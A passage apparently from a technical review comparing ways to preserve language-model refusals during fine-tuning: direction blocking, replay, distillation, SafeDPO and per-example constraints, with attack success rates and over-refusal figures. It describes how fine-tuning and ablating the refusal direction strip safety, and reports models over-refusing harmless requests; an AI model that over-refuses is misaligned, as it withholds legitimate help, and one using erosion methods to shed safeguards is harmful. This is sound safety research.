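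Intervening gives better evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered the cosine after 100 steps from 0.65 to −0.21 and reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, while the model still learned the task almost as well. Blocking is a constraint rather than a penalty, and this result suggests that constraining a well-chosen direction can prevent much of the harm without the trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

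The two results are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by their size in the alignment update and removed them from a finished model. The reversion direction comes from the model's training history, and the block applies during training, when the model can still adapt. The method's developers don't claim that it is the only direction safety depends on. The experiments used fine-tuning on harmless data, not SimPO on pairs where the refusal is the rejected response. With such pairs, the loss rewards moving away from refusals, and the model might learn to do so through directions the block doesn't cover.

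*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models return quickly to their earlier behaviour. In its experiments, base models received basic instruction training, then supervised fine-tuning to instil a target behaviour such as safety. Further training on reversed data rapidly returned them to their original performance, however many steps the first fine-tuning stage had lasted. If the same is true of refusals under preference training, longer safety training would not make them more durable. But reversed data directly oppose the earlier training, so a fast return is less surprising than it would be with harmless data, and the experiments did not use SimPO.

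### How the training objective changes refusal geometry

A developer who protects a refusal direction usually computes it once, from the aligned model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show that this direction depends partly on how the model learned to refuse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning, with ORPO, and with a version of supervised fine-tuning in which the model reasons about a request's safety before responding. They compared the refusal directions at each layer.

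In all three models, the directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the first two was about 0.8 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. By the earlier calculation, if a penalty applies to only one of two directions with a cosine of 0.72, each unit of unpenalised movement can still shift the model by 0.69 along the other.

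In Llama and Qwen, the length of the direction peaked in the middle layers after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning. A penalty on only the middle layers might therefore suit models trained with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO better than those trained with reasoning.

The layers where the refusal direction was longest were not always the ones with the largest causal effect on refusals. Nguyen and colleagues added the direction to the activations of the Gemma model trained with reasoning. This lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 points at the layers where the direction was longest, but by only 5.8 points at the layers that had seemed most important in causal tests. The experiment tested strengthening refusals rather than protecting them, but it suggests that developers should not choose layers by a single measure.

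The same intervention hardly changed Gemma's accuracy on a set of MMLU general-knowledge questions. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, it reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. So the overlap between refusals and useful abilities that Ponkshe and colleagues describe may be large in some models and small in others.

The experiment provides limited evidence about how refusals erode, for two reasons. All the models started as base models with no safety training, so the comparison shows how each objective installs refusals, and an aligned model may change much less during later training. The training data also differed between methods. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, whereas ORPO used 11,179 preference pairs from the safety dataset. Some of the differences between ORPO and the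 other methods could therefore come from the data.

Nguyen and colleagues did not include SimPO. Of the three objectives they did include, ORPO is the closest to it, apart from ORPO's imitation term. A more direct test would train copies of one aligned model with SimPO, DPO and ORPO on the same helpfulness pairs, and recompute the refusal direction at intervals. If the direction rotates quickly under SimPO, a penalty based on the original direction would protect refusals less and less as training went on.

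## Training on refusals directly as an alternative to penalties

Replay mixes harmful prompts paired with correct refusals into the later training data. A penalty on activations or weights works only if developers know which part of the model produces refusals, but replay doesn't require them to know this. It uses the ordinary imitation loss, whose gradient changes whichever weights make the refusal more probable.

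The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference. A penalty on movement along $a$ could not save the refusal of a prompt with a starting margin of 0.5, because the margin also depended on unpenalised movement along $b$. Suppose the developer drops the penalty and replays that prompt instead. If a refusal and an answer are the only possible responses, the imitation loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and the objective becomes

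$$a + b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) - \lambda\log\sigma(0.5 + 0.8\,a + 0.6\,b).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the minimum is at about $a = -0.23$ and $b = -0.42$. The margin ends at 0.07, so the model still refuses, but total movement in the direction training pushes, $-(a+b)$, falls from 2 to 0.65. With $\lambda = 4$, the margin ends at 0.56, higher than it started, but useful learning almost stops.

An output penalty on harmful prompts also acts on refusals directly, but only after the model's probabilities have moved away from their original values. Replay keeps pushing the refusal's probability towards 1, so it can teach refusals that the original model lacked, but it can also overshoot.

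### Early evidence from instruction tuning

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. When safety examples made up about 3% of the data, harmful responses fell substantially and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But with 2,000 examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, a problem that did not show up in the general benchmark scores.

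These models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse. It does not show whether replay preserves refusals a model already has.

### Replay compared with distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared replay with an output penalty on the same examples. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code generation, summaries in German, and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples for each task. They added a fixed set of 500 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset to the task data, with 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They kept only harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

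The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \nu\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}})^2\big].$$

The second term trains the model to imitate the 500 responses. The third, called distillation, penalises changes in the model's logits $\ell$ on those responses. Setting each of $\mu$ and $\nu$ to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training.

The table shows averages over three task orders. The attack success rate (ASR) comes from 240 plain HarmBench requests. The other columns show refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-hard, a harder set.

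| Model and training | ASR | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
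| Llama, replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. This preserved Llama's correct refusals, but also its many over-refusals and Mistral's harmful compliance. Replay nearly eliminated harmful responses in both models, but made them refuse far more harmless requests. Distillation did better here at the narrower goal of retaining an aligned model's existing refusals. Azarbal and colleagues likewise found a KL penalty preferable to mixing in examples.

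None of the methods noticeably reduced task performance. Mistral's code score, for example, ended between 53 and 54 with every method. Without protection, the damage to safety depended heavily on task order. Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across all six orders and was highest when the science questions came last.

Two features of the design may have made replay look more extreme than it needs to be. Replay examples made up only 9% of the data, but the loss averaged task tokens and replay tokens separately, so in a batch that contained both, the replay examples together counted as much as the task examples. The replay targets were also WildJailbreak's responses instead of the model's own, and imitating refusals from another source had made Bilibili's model refuse too often. Replaying the original model's refusals should act more like distillation, but Ruellan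 and Benavides-Prado did not test this.

The contrast between replay and distillation held across three seeds for one task order and in a single run on Gemma 2 9B. The safety tests used fixed, mostly plain requests, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA's projection to the finished task-only updates. The projection lowered Llama's ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised its refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. With the same threshold, Mistral's ASR was 72.4%, slightly higher than without the projection. They did not tune the threshold for each model, and in a separate Mistral run a higher threshold lowered the ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%.

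### The refusal direction after replay

The same study recomputed the refusal direction after each task. In the table, the cosine and relative length compare the final direction with the original. The last two columns show how many of 60 harmful prompts the model refused and what share of those refusals disappeared when the researchers removed the model's current refusal direction from its activations.

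| Model and training | Cosine | Relative length | Refusal rate | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.74 | 0.72 | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral, replay | 0.72 | 0.84 | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.98 | 1.01 | 70% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.96 | 0.99 | 94% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 64% | 65% |
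| Llama, replay | 0.83 | 0.91 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 1.00 | 1.01 | 98% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 95% | 54% |

Replay rotated the direction at least as far as task-only training did, even though replay increased refusals and task-only training reduced them. A penalty on this rotation would have discouraged both changes. The negative figure for Mistral means that removing the direction slightly increased refusals, but at a refusal rate of 15%, the increase amounts to only a few prompts.

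Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the direction is an unreliable proxy for safety. They are right, although part of the mismatch arises because the original Mistral was unsafe. In both models, distillation left both the direction and the behaviour nearly unchanged. The runs that combined replay and distillation are better evidence for their conclusion, because Mistral's direction barely rotated while its ASR fell from 52.1% to 7.1%.

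The most surprising result is that Llama's refusals after replay hardly depended on the extracted direction. They may have come to depend on another direction, or on a layer the study didn't examine, since it looked at only one layer per model. Replay may also have raised the refusal margins so far that the model still refused after losing part of them. The extracted direction could also be imprecise. The harmful prompts used to compute it came from OR-Bench and the harmless ones from XSTest, so it may partly reflect differences in style between the two datasets.

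### Safety labels in the preference data

Replay can conflict with preference data in which refusals are the rejected responses. In the earlier invented pair, SimPO pushes each token of a 20-token refusal down with a coefficient of 0.088. Replaying that refusal with weight $w$, with the loss averaged over its tokens, pushes each one up with a coefficient of $0.05w$. At $w = 1$, replay is too weak to stop the refusal's probability from falling. At $w = 4$, the two pushes on the first token balance when its probability is about 0.93, provided SimPO's loss weight stays at 0.88.

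Correcting the preference label removes the conflict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, do this with data that label each response as safe or unsafe as well as marking the more helpful one. If the chosen response is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them. It drops pairs in which both are unsafe. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - \delta\,(h_l - h_w)\Big),$$

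where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The margin $\delta$ applies only when a safe response beats an unsafe one. With $\delta = 5$, such a pair starts with a loss weight of 0.993 instead of 0.5.

The theory starts from the KL-penalised objective behind DPO and adds an absolute ban on unsafe responses, which is equivalent to giving each one a reward of minus infinity. If the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, the best model puts all its probability on safe responses. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on the reordered pairs has this same optimum. The margin doesn't change this optimum, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is already infinite.

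These proofs assume correct labels and describe an ideal solution. They do not guarantee that a finite training run will reach it, or that the model will refuse harmful prompts unlike those in the data. SafeDPO also leaves pairs of two refusals unchanged because both responses are safe, so likelihood displacement could still weaken refusals on those prompts.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table shows results on XSTest. Safe RLHF, a more complex method, uses reinforcement learning with separate models of helpfulness and harm.

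| Method | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| DPO without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100.0% | 12.4% |

Dropping harmful pairs helped little in the SafeDPO experiments, whereas filtering worked well in those by Bhalla and colleagues, probably because their models already refused most harmful requests. Human raters judged only 43% of the responses from SafeDPO's starting model safe, so it had fewer refusals to preserve. The reordering mattered more than the margin, since SafeDPO produced few unsafe responses even without the margin ($\delta = 0$).

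SafeDPO scored perfectly on harmful prompts but produced about three times as many over-refusals as DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Human raters gave it a helpfulness score of 0.499, compared with 0.868 for the starting model. They rated responses to 100 questions from the safety dataset, where a refusal may be the right response, so the drop does not measure helpfulness on ordinary requests.

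SimPO could use the same reordered pairs, but the proofs would not carry over because they depend on a reference model.

### A bound on each refusal

An average can obscure lost refusals. If the model refuses one prompt with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.41, the average is still 0.70. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) set a bound for each training prompt. The average log-probability per token of a standard refusal must be at least $c$ on each harmful prompt and below a separate limit on each harmless one. Subject to these constraints, training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions.

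Each example $i$ has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, which starts at zero. Let $v_i$ be the amount by which the refusal falls short of its bound. The pressure on that refusal during training is

$$\max(0,\; \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is fixed. After each visit, $\lambda_i$ changes by $\eta v_i$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $c = -0.2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and a refusal has an average log-probability of −0.7. The pressure is initially 1. If the refusal doesn't improve, the pressure rises to 1.25 after one update and 1.5 after two. If it then improves to −0.1, the pressure drops to 0.3 and the multiplier starts to shrink. For a refusal that exceeds its bound comfortably, the pressure is zero.

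A fixed penalty gives every example the same weight. A constraint on the average adjusts the weight but still applies the same one to all examples, so easy refusals can compensate for hard ones. Giving each example its own multiplier adds almost no computing time, since each multiplier is a single number and training already computes the violation.

Hounie and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B after fine-tuning it on 1,000 long Alpaca responses. The fine-tuned model refused none of the held-out harmful prompts, so this experiment also tests installing refusals. They then trained it with harmful prompts from three BeaverTails categories (violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations) and tested it on 600 others from the same categories. The win rate compares the trained model's responses to ordinary instructions with the starting model's. The last column comes from a different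 dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Method | Win rate | BeaverTails refusals | Harmless responses, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, $\delta = 10$ | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Strictest constraint on the average | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Bound on each example | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Bounds with some violations allowed | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |

Individual bounds gave nearly the same refusal rate as the strictest average constraint, with a modestly smaller loss of helpfulness. They had a clearer effect on the worst cases. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 per token with individual bounds and 0.31 with an average constraint. For a 20-token refusal, a violation of 0.09 per token makes the refusal about 6 times less probable than the bound requires, and 0.31 makes it almost 500 times less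 probable.

The comparison with SafeDPO is less reliable. In another summary of these experiments, Hounie and colleagues report that 47% of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, plus or minus 30 points, whereas SafeDPO's developers reported about 97% on the same dataset with a different starting model.

Constraining a model on training prompts does not guarantee that the bounds will hold on unseen prompts, even from the same dataset. When Hounie and colleagues first trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the constraints changed the probabilities on the training data but had almost no effect on the test data. They then switched to BeaverTails and kept only examples on which all the human labellers agreed.

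They also compared individual bounds with SimPO on deciding when to call a software tool, ask for more information or report that no suitable tool was available. SimPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, while individual bounds kept the chosen ones probable. SimPO still made the model much better at recognising requests it could not fulfil, raising the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 8.5% to 76.7%. SimPO had only a small effect on refusals in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, but they counted the refusals that their models wrote themselves. The test here only checked which of four given responses the model gave the highest probability, and SimPO trains such rankings directly.

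### Over-refusal, coverage and data

Later work mostly supports Bianchi and colleagues' warning about adding too many refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that small, carefully selected sets of safety examples work well, and that larger ones bring diminishing gains and more over-refusal. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, even ten harmful examples caused significant over-refusal, though they restored refusals about as well as 1,000 did. The models had learned to rely on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question".

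The harmless examples in the mixture matter too. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that the data from Bianchi and colleagues included no examples of answering prompts that only look harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that generic Alpaca instructions don't make up for the lack of such examples. In one reinforcement learning run that included these instructions, the refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts rose from 10% to 67%. Harmless prompts that shared features with the harmful training prompts worked much better. This fits a smaller comparison by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, in which raising the harmless share of the replay examples from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised its ASR by 1 to 6 points.

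Changing the training responses can also reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on explanations of why a request is harmful, without explicit refusal statements. These models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, with or without explanations, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

Gaps in what the safety examples cover are harder to fix by adjusting proportions. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). *DataRx* (2026) reports that, during fine-tuning on school maths, a few examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced the ASR, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the model overfitted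 to the narrow range of risks in those examples.

The methods also need different data. Replay needs only prompts and suitable responses, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500. Individual bounds can reuse one standard refusal, but the experiment used about 12,000 harmful prompts. SafeDPO needs a safety label for both responses in every preference pair, and swapping the responses in a pair helps only if one of them is safe. If every response to a harmful prompt complies, developers have to write or generate a refusal before they can use the preference data to train the model to refuse that prompt.
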